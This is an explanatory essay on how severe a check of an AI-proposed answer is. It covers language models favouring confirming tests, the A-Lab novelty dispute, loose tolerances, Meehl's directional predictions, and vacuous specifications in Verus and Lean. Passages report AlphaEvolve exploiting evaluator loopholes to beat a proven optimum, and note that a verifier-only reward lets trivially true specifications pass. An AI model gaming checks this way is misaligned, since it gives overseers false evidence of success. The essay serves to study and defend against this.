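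A higher ratio of negative to positive tests did not always go with more success. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of twelve rules that fitted the starting triple and told them all twelve were equally likely. The models had five guesses and four tests, and succeeded in 69% to 79% of games. This game was easier, since five different random guesses would succeed 42% of the time. The Think-in-Opposites prompt raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success stayed at 79%. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the simplicity of the game. Another possible reason is that the best test for a player with a list of rival rules is one that splits the list, whether that test is positive or negative.

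Bertolazzi and colleagues used categories of things instead of numbers, partly because language models have probably seen the 2-4-6 task in their training data. The player, a language model, might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to work out that the hidden category is animals. On each of up to 20 turns, it can either propose three more items, along with the guess it is testing, or give a final answer. A second copy of the same model judges whether the items belong and whether the final answer is correct.

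Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, 75%, while GPT-5-Nano solved only 12%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Models with a higher share of positive tests solved fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and between 66% and 82% of those by the models without reasoning. In a statistical model fitted to all 1,200 games, which allowed for differences between the language models, the estimated odds of success in a game with only positive tests were about 2% of the odds in a game with none. Mistakes by the judging copy made little difference to the results.

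But the game favours negative tests. The researchers drew the starting items from a subcategory of the hidden category, such as vertebrates within animals, so that a player's first guess would usually be too narrow. Eleven of the twelve models guessed too narrowly on more than half of their turns. The correlation therefore shows which models use a strategy that suits this game. It would probably be weaker, and could reverse, if the hidden categories were usually narrower than the players' guesses.

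A player that refutes its guess also has to think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B's tests refuted its current guess 59% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat, which solved the most games. In 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games, at least one guess was about the words themselves, such as their first letters, rather than their meaning.

These games are good evidence that many language models, when they choose their own tests, tend to choose ones that should pass if their current guess is right. That is a reason to be careful with a check proposed by the same AI that proposed the answer. The evidence that this habit causes failure is weaker, because the correlations could arise from stronger models being better at both testing and guessing. The prompt experiments give better evidence because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the model the same, but the results were mixed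 for models without reasoning.

The games do not measure how often an AI's proposed laboratory experiments would pass if its answer were false. In the games, tests use no resources, the replies are almost always accurate, and there is always a simple rule to find. The researchers also decided in advance how the true rule would relate to the likely first guess, a relation that a scientist cannot know. Jhaveri and colleagues list scientific discovery among the settings where they have not yet tested their methods.

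The researchers tested whether better testing habits carry over from one game to another. They trained Qwen3-32B on the tests it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and its success rate without the prompt rose from 41% to 64% in the first game. In a second game, where the player must work out which objects switch on a machine, its success rate rose from 57% to 77%. But the much smaller Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, improved only from 32% to 34% in the second game, which could easily be chance.

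### New materials or known ones

A dispute about an autonomous laboratory shows what can happen when a real experiment does not separate rival answers. In 2023 a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The lab's robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products, while software chooses the recipes and interprets the results. The team reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets. The targets came mainly from the Materials Project, a database that includes compounds predicted by computation.

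The lab checked its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter from a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The software compared the measured pattern with the patterns of candidate compounds, including the target, and picked the most likely ones. A second program then adjusted a model of each chosen crystal until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. The lab stopped looking for better recipes once the target made up more than half of the sample.

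Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. They thought that the lab had misidentified most of them and that other chemists had already reported the rest. In their view, two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms.

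In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chlorides. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound can look like a new prediction. The two versions are rival answers to the question of what the robots made.

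X-ray diffraction can sometimes distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one, because ordering often adds peaks to the pattern or changes the strength of existing ones. But X-rays scatter from electrons, so if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, both versions can give practically the same pattern. A good match with the target is then no evidence that the product is ordered, and therefore no evidence that it is new.

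Even when the patterns differ, comparing how well the two models fit can be misleading. An ordered structure usually has lower symmetry, so its refinement has more parameters to adjust, and it may fit a little better even if the product is disordered. Leeman and colleagues recommend choosing the more symmetrical structure when the two fit about equally well.

They also argue that nobody can prove a material is new with a positive testing strategy, which looks only for evidence that confirms the hypothesis. They think this strategy can be appropriate when there is only one working hypothesis, but not in a field with so many known materials. A chemist who tries to make a compound of elements X, Y and Z should also ask whether compounds of X with Y, X with Z, or Y with Z could explain the pattern, and whether some starting powder is left over.

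The A-Lab did compare its targets with some rivals. It trained its pattern-matching software on known structures from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database that shared elements with the target. But Leeman and colleagues point out that this database omits many known compounds, especially disordered ones. The software measured its confidence by counting how many of 100 variants of its neural network agreed. All 100 chose from the same list, so their agreement could not show that the right compound was missing.

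To establish that a material is new, chemists often need other measurements as well. Some techniques measure which elements are present and in what proportions, but they usually give an average over the sample, which may not match any compound in a mixture. Leeman and colleagues therefore consider a pure sample an important part of the evidence. Even in a pure sample, the right composition would not show whether the atoms were ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions can contain the same elements in the same proportions.

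The A-Lab team has since corrected its paper in response to concerns about its identification of compounds by diffraction and its claims of novelty (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), no longer has "novel" in its title and reports 36 successes from 57 targets. In four more cases that the lab originally counted as successes, the team now considers the diffraction evidence inconclusive because known compounds could also explain the pattern. A summary line on the corrected paper still mentions 41 novel compounds and 58 targets.

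For the correction, Szymanski and colleagues reanalysed the original diffraction data by hand and looked for known compounds that could account for the peaks. They say that in each of the 36 remaining cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. This is close to the test Leeman and colleagues had asked for, and it answers part of the criticism, because a sample containing only other known compounds should have failed it.

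The reanalysis does not answer the criticism about disorder, because the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version with the same composition and crystal structure. Disorder, the main rival explanation, therefore no longer counts against a success. The paper also now uses "new" to mean absent from the data that the lab's recipe software learned from, and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. All 36 successes could therefore stand even if Leeman and colleagues are right that none of the materials was new to science.

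The remaining claim is that the lab can make compounds for which its software had no recipe. That is an achievement, but a smaller one than discovering dozens of materials. The team also takes its success rate as evidence that computation can identify materials that chemists can make, but this evidence is weaker when the product is disordered, because the team computed the stability of the ordered version.

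Newer tools have the same problem. In a seminar abstract, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) says that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. He discusses MatterGen, a Microsoft tool for proposing new materials, which predicted the compound TaCr₂O₆. When chemists made it, the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered.

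## Tolerances and predictions too loose to fail

A check usually accepts a range of results, so it can pass both an answer and its rivals even when they predict different numbers. Suppose an AI predicts that a new filter will remove 40% of a pollutant, and suppose any value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the measurement. If the engineers accept any result within 20 percentage points of the prediction, results from 20% to 60% pass, so the prediction has a 40% chance of passing by luck. If they accept only results within 2 points, the chance is 4%.

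If a prediction has a prior probability of 0.3 and true predictions pass 95% of the time, a pass raises its probability to 0.50 under the wide tolerance and 0.91 under the narrow one.

These rates depend on the range as much as on the tolerance. If filters of this type always remove between 30% and 50%, a tolerance of 20 points accepts every possible result, and a tolerance of 2 points still passes 20% of the time by luck. Stating the tolerance as a percentage can make this hard to see. For example, a prediction that a patient's temperature will be 310 kelvin, accurate to 2%, allows an error of about 6 degrees either way. It therefore covers everything from 31 to 43 degrees Celsius, which includes nearly every living patient.

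A tolerance can also be too narrow for the instrument. If the filter measurement has a standard error of 5 points, a filter that removes 40% will give a reading within 2 points of 40 only 31% of the time. The check would reject most true predictions, and a pass would raise the probability that the prediction is true to only 0.77. To use the narrow tolerance properly, the engineers would have to average about 24 independent readings.

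### The bending of starlight in 1919

A tolerance that is narrow compared with the whole plausible range may still be too wide to separate two particular rivals. The 1919 eclipse expeditions faced this problem. In *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (1920), the British astronomers Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and Charles Davidson named three possibilities that they especially wanted to tell apart. Gravity might not bend light at all. It might bend a ray that just grazes the sun by 0.87 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree), as follows from Newton's law. Or it might bend that ray by 1.75 seconds, as Einstein's general relativity predicts.

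Mayo gives the results with modern standard errors in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* (2018), a chapter of her book. A small telescope at Sobral in Brazil gave a deflection of 1.98 with a standard error of 0.18. The telescope on the island of Principe, where clouds hid most of the stars, gave 1.61 with a standard error of 0.45.

The two predictions differ by 0.88 arcseconds, so a tolerance around Einstein's value has to be well below that. The table compares a loose tolerance of 1 arcsecond with one of 0.44, half the difference, assuming random, normally distributed errors.

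| Accepted distance from 1.75 | Standard error | Chance of a pass if Einstein's value is true | Chance of a pass if Newton's value is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.45 (Principe) | 97% | 61% |
| 1.00 | 0.18 (Sobral) | 100% | 75% |
| 0.44 | 0.45 (Principe) | 67% | 16% |
| 0.44 | 0.18 (Sobral) | 99% | 0.7% |

If Newton's value of 0.87 is correct, the loose tolerance makes the wrong theory more likely to pass with the better telescope. This is because 0.87 lies within the accepted range of 0.75 to 2.75, and a precise telescope's readings will seldom fall outside that range.

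Under the sloppy tolerance, a third result would also have counted in Einstein's favour. Another telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, only 0.06 from Newton's value, according to *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020). The astronomers discarded its plates because the images were out of focus. Later writers accused Eddington, who believed in Einstein's theory, of throwing out inconvenient data. But *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) uses the surviving letters and worksheets to show that the decision was almost certainly made by Dyson, who was sceptical of the theory. Davidson, who operated the telescope, had also judged the telescope untrustworthy before the analysis began, according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019).

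More dubiously, Dyson averaged the two Sobral results, 1.98 and 0.93, in a draft of the report and got 1.83, which he called very close to Einstein's value of 1.75. The average was closer to that value than either result was. Eddington objected that the two results were too far apart to combine, and that it was arbitrary to improve the agreement by mixing in a result that plainly disagreed. He was right, because a contradiction between two instruments is a reason to distrust at least one of them, and checking only their average would have missed it.

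Whether the Principe result excludes Newton's value of 0.87 depends on the margin of error. Eddington worked in probable errors, the distance within which half of all readings fall, and allowed two of them on either side. That gives a range of 1.01 to 2.21 for Principe, which he called "just about sufficient" to exclude Newton's value. A modern 95% margin gives a wider range, 0.73 to 2.49, which includes both predictions. The Sobral result excludes Newton's value under either margin. The claim that the deflection exceeds 0.87 has a severity of 0.95 at Principe and more than 0.999 at Sobral.

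The two results together could not have distinguished Einstein's 1.75 from a rival theory that predicted 2.0. According to Mayo, stringent estimates became possible only when astronomers could use radio waves from quasars, which can be measured without an eclipse.

### Predictions of direction alone

Many predictions do not include a number. An AI might answer that one thing increases another and propose to check whether the difference is in the predicted direction. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that a worthless theory passes this kind of check about half the time.

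Meehl's argument starts from the claim that, in the social sciences, almost any two groups differ at least slightly on almost any measurement, because people who differ in one respect, such as religion or social class, also differ slightly in many others. He and David Lykken examined 45 variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables.

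Meehl then imagined two urns, one full of theories and one full of experiments. Someone draws one of each at random and supposes the theory predicts that the experimental group will score higher than the control group. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, but the prediction is still right about half the time, because the groups almost always differ and the difference is equally likely to go either way.

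With a small sample, random error often hides the difference, and a test of the worthless theory usually fails to reach significance. A larger sample reduces that error. Suppose the two groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, in a direction unrelated to the theory. Suppose also that researchers count the theory as confirmed if a one-sided test at the 0.025 level finds a difference in the predicted direction.

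| People in each group | Chance that a worthless theory passes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 50% |

So better data make the check less severe, as the better telescope did with the loose tolerance. Meehl italicized this point in his first paragraph, but it is easy to overlook. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a writer on a Columbia University statistics blog admits having missed it before.

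A larger sample makes the test of the statistical claim more severe, as it did in the yield trial, but not the test of the theory. A trial with 5,000 people in each group is a very severe test of the claim that one group scores higher than the other. It is a poor test of the theory meant to explain the difference, because that theory would pass half the time even if it were false. Meehl thought that psychologists tended to transfer their confidence from the statistical claim to the theory. He compared this to a theory in meteorology that "successfully" predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of the month.

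Several correct predictions of direction are better evidence than one. A worthless theory would get all ten of ten independent directions right only about once in 1,000 attempts. But Meehl complained that reviewers tended to count successes against failures and to be satisfied if a theory had somewhat more successes. A worthless theory would get at least seven of ten right 17% of the time.

The chance of passing by luck can also exceed one half. Suppose agronomists think a new soil treatment could change yields by anything from −1 to 5 units, with every value equally likely. An AI that predicts only that the treatment will raise yields would then have an 83% chance of being right by luck, because five-sixths of that range is above zero.

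Meehl conceded that his argument was less convincing for true experiments, where researchers assign people to groups at random, though he thought it still held. In a randomised trial, a soil treatment that has no effect at all passes only 2.5% of the time, however many plots there are. The argument is strongest for observational data, such as the health survey in which Fa and Culjak's two agents looked for a link between vitamin D and depression. In a large enough survey, an agent will probably find some association between almost any two variables, so finding one is weak evidence for the mechanism the agent proposes.

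### Point predictions, and fields that cannot make them

Meehl's comparison with physics suggests testing numerical predictions instead of directional ones. A physical theory usually predicts a value or the shape of a curve, and physicists ask whether the measurement differs from the prediction in either direction. As measurements improve, the range of acceptable results shrinks, and a false theory is less likely to land inside it. Meehl (1990) therefore concluded that greater statistical power makes tests harder to pass for strong theories, which predict numbers, and easier to pass for weak ones, which predict only a direction. Swoyer and Monson (1975) stress that this difference depends on whether a prediction is numerical or directional, not on which science it comes from, although directional predictions are much more common in psychology.

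If the AI predicted that the soil treatment would add 2 units, give or take 0.2, it would be right by luck only 7% of the time instead of 83%.

Meehl himself objected that many fields have no theory from which to derive such a number. He called this "nobody's fault" and thought it unrealistic for psychologists to force their theories into numerical form too early. An AI can always supply a number, but a number that does not follow from its theory does not test the theory. If the AI guesses 2 units and the trial finds 2 units, the result supports the number but not necessarily the AI's explanation for it.

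A theory can make a riskier prediction without specifying an exact value. It might predict the order of four groups, which a random guess gets right once in 24 attempts. Or it might predict that the difference will exceed a size that background correlations rarely reach. In the example with 5,000 people in each group, the real difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, so a worthless theory would almost never pass if the observed difference had to be at least a fifth of a standard deviation.

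Point predictions have the opposite problem when the data are very precise, because few theories are exactly right. If the treatment really adds 2.01 units, a large enough trial will reject a prediction of exactly 2. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, responded to Meehl's paradox with the "good-enough principle". When an AI's answer is checked, the people who will use it can say beforehand how large an error they would accept. A grower who would buy the treatment for any gain above 1.5 units has no reason to reject the prediction over a hundredth of a unit.

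A narrow prediction also carries little risk if its defenders can explain away every failure. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl criticised investigators who are pleased when the numbers come out as forecast but do not necessarily abandon the theory when they don't. Mayo thinks he was confused on this point, because a test may have had little chance of detecting a real effect. At Principe, for example, Einstein's theory would have failed the 0.44 tolerance a third of the time even if it were true, so a failure there would have been weak evidence against it. Her argument justifies keeping the theory only if the investigators knew the instrument was weak before they got the unwelcome result.

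### Good fits from flexible models

A model can also match the data closely because it is flexible enough to match almost any data. Suppose an AI proposes a fourth-degree polynomial that relates crop yield to the amount of fertiliser, and growers have measured the yield at five levels of fertiliser. The polynomial has five adjustable constants, so some choice of them will reproduce any five yields exactly. Checking the formula against those yields therefore has zero severity.

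Adjusting a constant to fit the result hides how loose the prediction is. In the filter example, a model that could produce any value from 20% to 60% by adjusting one constant would match 40% of the possible results, the same false-pass rate as a tolerance of 20 points. But after the adjustment the model's error would be zero, and a reader who saw only the error would think the prediction was precise.

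Two psychologists, Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argued that a good fit alone should not increase anyone's belief in a theory. (This Roberts is not the critic of severity discussed above.) They say that a reader also needs to know three things:

- what the theory could not have fitted;
- how firmly the data rule that out;
- how likely other results were.

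The five yields did not test the fertiliser formula, because no set of five yields could have contradicted it. The Principe measurement was a weak test because its margin of error was so wide. It is easy to forget that a test is also weak if the prediction rules out only results that nobody expects. For example, a model of memory might be able to produce only curves in which people remember less as time passes. It would rule out every curve that rises, but nobody expects people to remember a list of words better after a month than after a day, so the model would fit every plausible result.

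Roberts and Pashler also said that they knew of no lasting theory whose initial support came from good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that in the three examples from outside psychology, it was clear how the theory limited the possible results, so the data might plausibly have contradicted it. They dismissed the three from psychology as flawed. The historical claim is hard to settle, but the argument does not depend on it, because a perfect fit to five yields would be worthless as evidence even if some great theory had started that way.

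In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) argues, in nearly the same terms as Mayo, that a fit strongly supports a theory only if the theory could plausibly have failed. The growers could meet this requirement by measuring yields at ten levels of fertiliser, or by fixing the constants with the first five yields and predicting the next five.

### A score better than the best possible

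An AI that searches for high scores can find slack in a numerical check that the check's designers did not notice. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, starts with a few simple programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, and a separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores each new version. The next round starts from the highest scorers. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best on another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

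Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only on a grid, a function that dips below zero between the grid points will pass.

One problem asks how few triangles a very large network can contain, given the share of all possible connections that are present. The answer is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

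But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations that no network can achieve. When half of all possible connections are present, the minimum share of triangles is 0, and when two thirds are, it is 0.222. Halfway between, the line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, which made its area smaller than the area under the true curve. Georgiev and colleagues quickly realised that something was wrong because another mathematician had already proved what the best possible curve was, but on an unsolved problem the same score would have looked like a record.

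They fixed the evaluator by replacing the straight lines with bounds that the true curve can never exceed. The minimum share of triangles never falls as connections are added, and it never rises more than three times as fast as the share of connections. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and scored the area under all of these lines. That area always contains the area under the true curve, so no proposal can beat the optimum. For the two points in the example, the new estimate halfway between them is 0.222, much higher than the true 0.119. Any error in the approximation now makes a proposal's score worse, so AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by finding better networks. It then converged on the correct curve.

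The problem of how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another shows how small the tolerance sometimes has to be. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the evaluator added up the squared differences from 2, and a total of zero would be a solution. For seven cylinders, which was already known to be possible, AlphaEvolve reached a total of about 10⁻²³. For eight, which is an open question, it could not get below 0.003. If that total were spread evenly over the 28 pairs, each distance would be off by only about 0.01, or half a percent, and an evaluator that accepted errors of 1% would have counted the open question as solved. Even 10⁻²³ is not a proof, although Georgiev and colleagues say that known techniques could turn a result that close into one. They also required the cylinders to meet within a cube with sides of 100, so that AlphaEvolve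 could not exploit rounding errors by making the cylinders almost parallel.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics. Sometimes exact arithmetic removes the tolerance altogether. One of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied is to find how often a given number of points can lie on a given number of lines. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so it cannot reliably tell a point on a line from a point very close to it. For their first experiments, the researchers therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions of whole numbers. A computer can check these cases exactly, so a near miss scores nothing. However, the best arrangement might need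 coordinates that are not fractions, and the restricted search would never find it.

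## Criteria that any answer satisfies

A pass criterion is vacuous if every answer satisfies it, or at least every answer of the right form. The criterion's false-pass rate is 100% however the answer is wrong, so its severity is zero. Narrowing the tolerance doesn't make such a check stricter, because the result doesn't depend on the answer.

Vacuous criteria are most surprising in formal verification, where a pass means that a computer has checked a mathematical proof.

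### Specifications that every program meets

To verify a program, someone writes a specification with a precondition, which states the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. The program meets the specification if, whenever the precondition holds before a run, the postcondition holds after it. A verifier such as Verus, which checks Rust programs, tries to prove this for all inputs. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, so a proof looks like the most severe check available.

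*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of specifications written by AI, describes two loopholes in the definition. If no input satisfies the precondition, the program never has to do anything. If every possible result satisfies the postcondition, no run can violate it. Either way, every program meets the specification, including one that returns nonsense, and the verifier correctly reports success. The paper's definition also covers only runs that finish, so a program that loops forever meets any specification. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the program to finish.

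Theorems have the same structure, with assumptions in place of the precondition and a conclusion in place of the postcondition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example in Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. The theorem assumes that a whole number *x* is both less than 0 and greater than 0, and concludes that *x* has some property P. Together the assumptions imply *x* < *x*, which is false, and anything follows from a falsehood, so *x* has property P. The same proof works whether P is "*x* is even" or "*x* is the largest prime number". The theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof, but no number satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem doesn't establish anything about any number.

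Contradictions in real theorems are harder to see. CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, once included a problem about an infinite word whose smallest period is N, meaning that N is the smallest positive number of places the word can be shifted without changing it. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. This wrongly excluded zero, since shifting a word by zero places never changes it. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a solver could prove the theorem in a few lines without any combinatorics. The correct version excludes only periods between zero and N.

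A specification can also be too weak without being vacuous. In an example from VerusEval, a program has to return a shortest list from a collection. The AI's specification requires the result to be as long as the shortest list but doesn't require it to be in the collection. A program that finds the shortest length and returns that many zeros would pass verification, even though it would return [0] for a collection containing only [1, 2] and [3]. The specification is a severe check for results of the wrong length, but it accepts any result of the right length, including lists that aren't in the collection.

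### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if every program that meets it does what the user intended, so an unsound one can pass incorrect programs. It is complete if every program that does what the user intended meets it, so an incomplete one rejects some correct programs. A vacuous specification is always complete but as unsound as a specification can be, because every program meets it.

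The table shows how each half of a specification can be faulty. The program must remove the element at position *k* from a list of *n* elements, with positions numbered from 0. The two faulty preconditions come from the paper on *VERINA*, a set of programming tasks in Lean (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | *k* is less than *n* − 1 | Unsound: a program that crashes on the last element passes |
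| Precondition too broad | *k* is less than *n* + 1 | Incomplete: a correct program fails because position *n* does not exist |
| Postcondition too loose | The result has *n* − 1 elements | Unsound: a program that removes the wrong element passes |
| Postcondition too tight | The result is also in increasing order | Incomplete: a correct program fails on unsorted lists |

Published papers use "sound" and "complete" in conflicting ways. VERINA and VerusEval use them as defined here. Huang and colleagues call a specification sound if the program obeys it, and complete if it excludes everything the program cannot do. They compare the specification with the program instead of with the user's intention, so a specification that exactly described a buggy program would be both sound and complete by their definitions. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the words as VERINA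 does for postconditions but swaps them for preconditions, so the first row of the table would count as incomplete.

### How often AI-written specifications are too weak

Ye and colleagues gave ten general-purpose language models 189 programming tasks and asked them to write a specification for each. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks, with one attempt per task. It wrote correct code for 72.6%. The evaluator accepted a specification if it found no test that contradicted the specification, even when it could not prove the specification right, so the 52.3% may be slightly too high. Newer models probably do better.

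Agarwal and colleagues tested six more recent models on 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Each model had to turn a problem written in English into a Verus specification. The researchers then tried the specification on specific inputs and outputs, including some that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. The specification should accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

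| Model | Passes the tests it should accept | Passes all tests | Share of the first group that then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should also accepted something they should have rejected. A specification that is always true would pass every test of what it should accept, but it would fail every task once the researchers added tests of what it should reject. Before submitting, a model could try its specification on three sample tests, but all three were of the first kind, so an always-true specification would have passed them.

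GPT-5.3-Codex often understood the problems whose specifications it got wrong. The researchers had results for its programs on 187 of these problems, and it had solved 153 in Python. When they asked it to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that a test had shown to be wrong.

VerusEval is the largest of these studies and shows most directly how much a verified result can mean. Wang and colleagues had five models produce 13,716 files, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. Verus accepted 7,081 files that included the required program. The researchers then checked these files in three more ways. They tried to prove that the precondition is impossible to satisfy or the postcondition always true, tested the specification on sample inputs and outputs, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference specification for the task.

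Only 2,995 of the accepted files, or 42.3%, passed all three, but the rest were not necessarily worthless. The researchers proved only 104 specifications vacuous, about 1.5% of the accepted files. For 2,083 specifications, the only evidence against them was a failed attempt to prove that they matched the reference, which can happen because the prover is weak. Some specifications differed from the reference by being stricter. Verus proved 69% of the accepted specifications sound, so if the references are right, at most 31% could let through a program that should fail.

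The references are not always right. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious-looking references from the 762 and found probable defects in 36, six of which were vacuous. In 17 of the accepted files, the AI's specification and the reference were both vacuous, so they counted as equivalent. Another reference, for a program that finds the smallest number in a list, did not require the result to be in the list. All 11 accepted AI specifications for that task did require it, which counted against them in the comparison with the reference.

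Counting only verified files can reward weak specifications. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow got 77.0% of its files accepted, and the StarVerus workflow got 73.4%. But among the specifications that could be scored, 12.6% of those from AutoVerus had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of those from StarVerus. Huang and colleagues see the same problem in training. If a model's reward depends only on whether a verifier such as Verus accepts its work, a postcondition of "true" gets the same reward as an accurate one.

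### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Benchmarks that measure how well AI systems prove theorems have also relied on specifications that nobody checked closely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five Lean benchmarks for defects, including several published versions of some, for a total of 13 versions and 10,318 problems. Their software flagged 4,833 possible defects and proved that something was wrong in 398 cases. Because the same problem can appear in several versions, neither number gives the share of faulty problems.

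At most 120 of the 398 proven defects are vacuous theorems, which have contradictory assumptions. In another 199, all in the benchmark ProverBench, a file asserts something as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If an axiom states the result that a solver is supposed to prove, the solver can cite it instead of proving it. Another 79 are theorems that a specific counterexample shows to be false.

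A false theorem causes the opposite error, because no correct proof can pass. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark uses the formula *b*² − 4*b* + 5 for positive whole numbers *b*. Its Lean version uses natural numbers, for which Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so for *b* = 1 the formula gives 5 instead of 2. The theorem is that the formula's values include every number of the form *a*² + 1. The number 2 has this form but is missing under Lean's arithmetic, so the theorem is false. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven defects and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

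Benchmark scores can therefore be too low because some problems are impossible and too high because others are weaker than intended, and the two errors may partly cancel out. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that provers scored lower on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, after human experts repaired weak statements in it. They also describe Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its Lean statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof.

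Even a well-stated theorem is no use if Lean's kernel never checks the proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a proof-search command called `apply?` could leave a gap in a proof, and a second error could then stop Lean before it warned about the gap. Lean then reported no errors even though the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

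### Detecting vacuous theorems automatically

Software can catch many vacuous theorems without understanding what they are about. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, built two detectors while translating a reference work, the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built another. Together they give this procedure:

1. Try to prove the theorem with trivial methods. Lean has one command for statements that are true by definition and another that applies standard simplifications. If either completes the proof, the theorem may say nothing beyond its own definitions.
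2. Ignore the conclusion and try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, using simplification and automatic arithmetic.
3. If the theorem already has a proof, replace the conclusion with an opaque statement, one that Lean knows nothing about, and see whether the proof still compiles.

For the theorem about a number that is both negative and positive, step 2 finds the contradiction immediately. In step 3, the proof would still compile with the opaque conclusion because it never used P. A proof that works for a statement we know nothing about would work for any statement, including a false one, so the assumptions almost certainly contradict each other.

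Step 2 can miss a contradiction that takes real mathematics to find. Step 3 avoids this problem because whoever wrote the proof has already found the contradiction. But step 3 needs a finished proof, and because it examines that proof instead of the theorem, it will not detect contradictory assumptions if the proof doesn't use the contradiction.

A theorem about the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, showed that step 3 was needed. The reference work lists the function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, in one quarter of the complex plane in order of increasing distance from the origin. But the Lean version assumed that the list included every zero in that quarter and that their real parts kept increasing. The function is symmetrical, so each zero far out near the real axis has a mirror image near the imaginary axis, with a tiny real part. Whichever zero comes first in the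 list, another has a smaller real part, so no such list exists.

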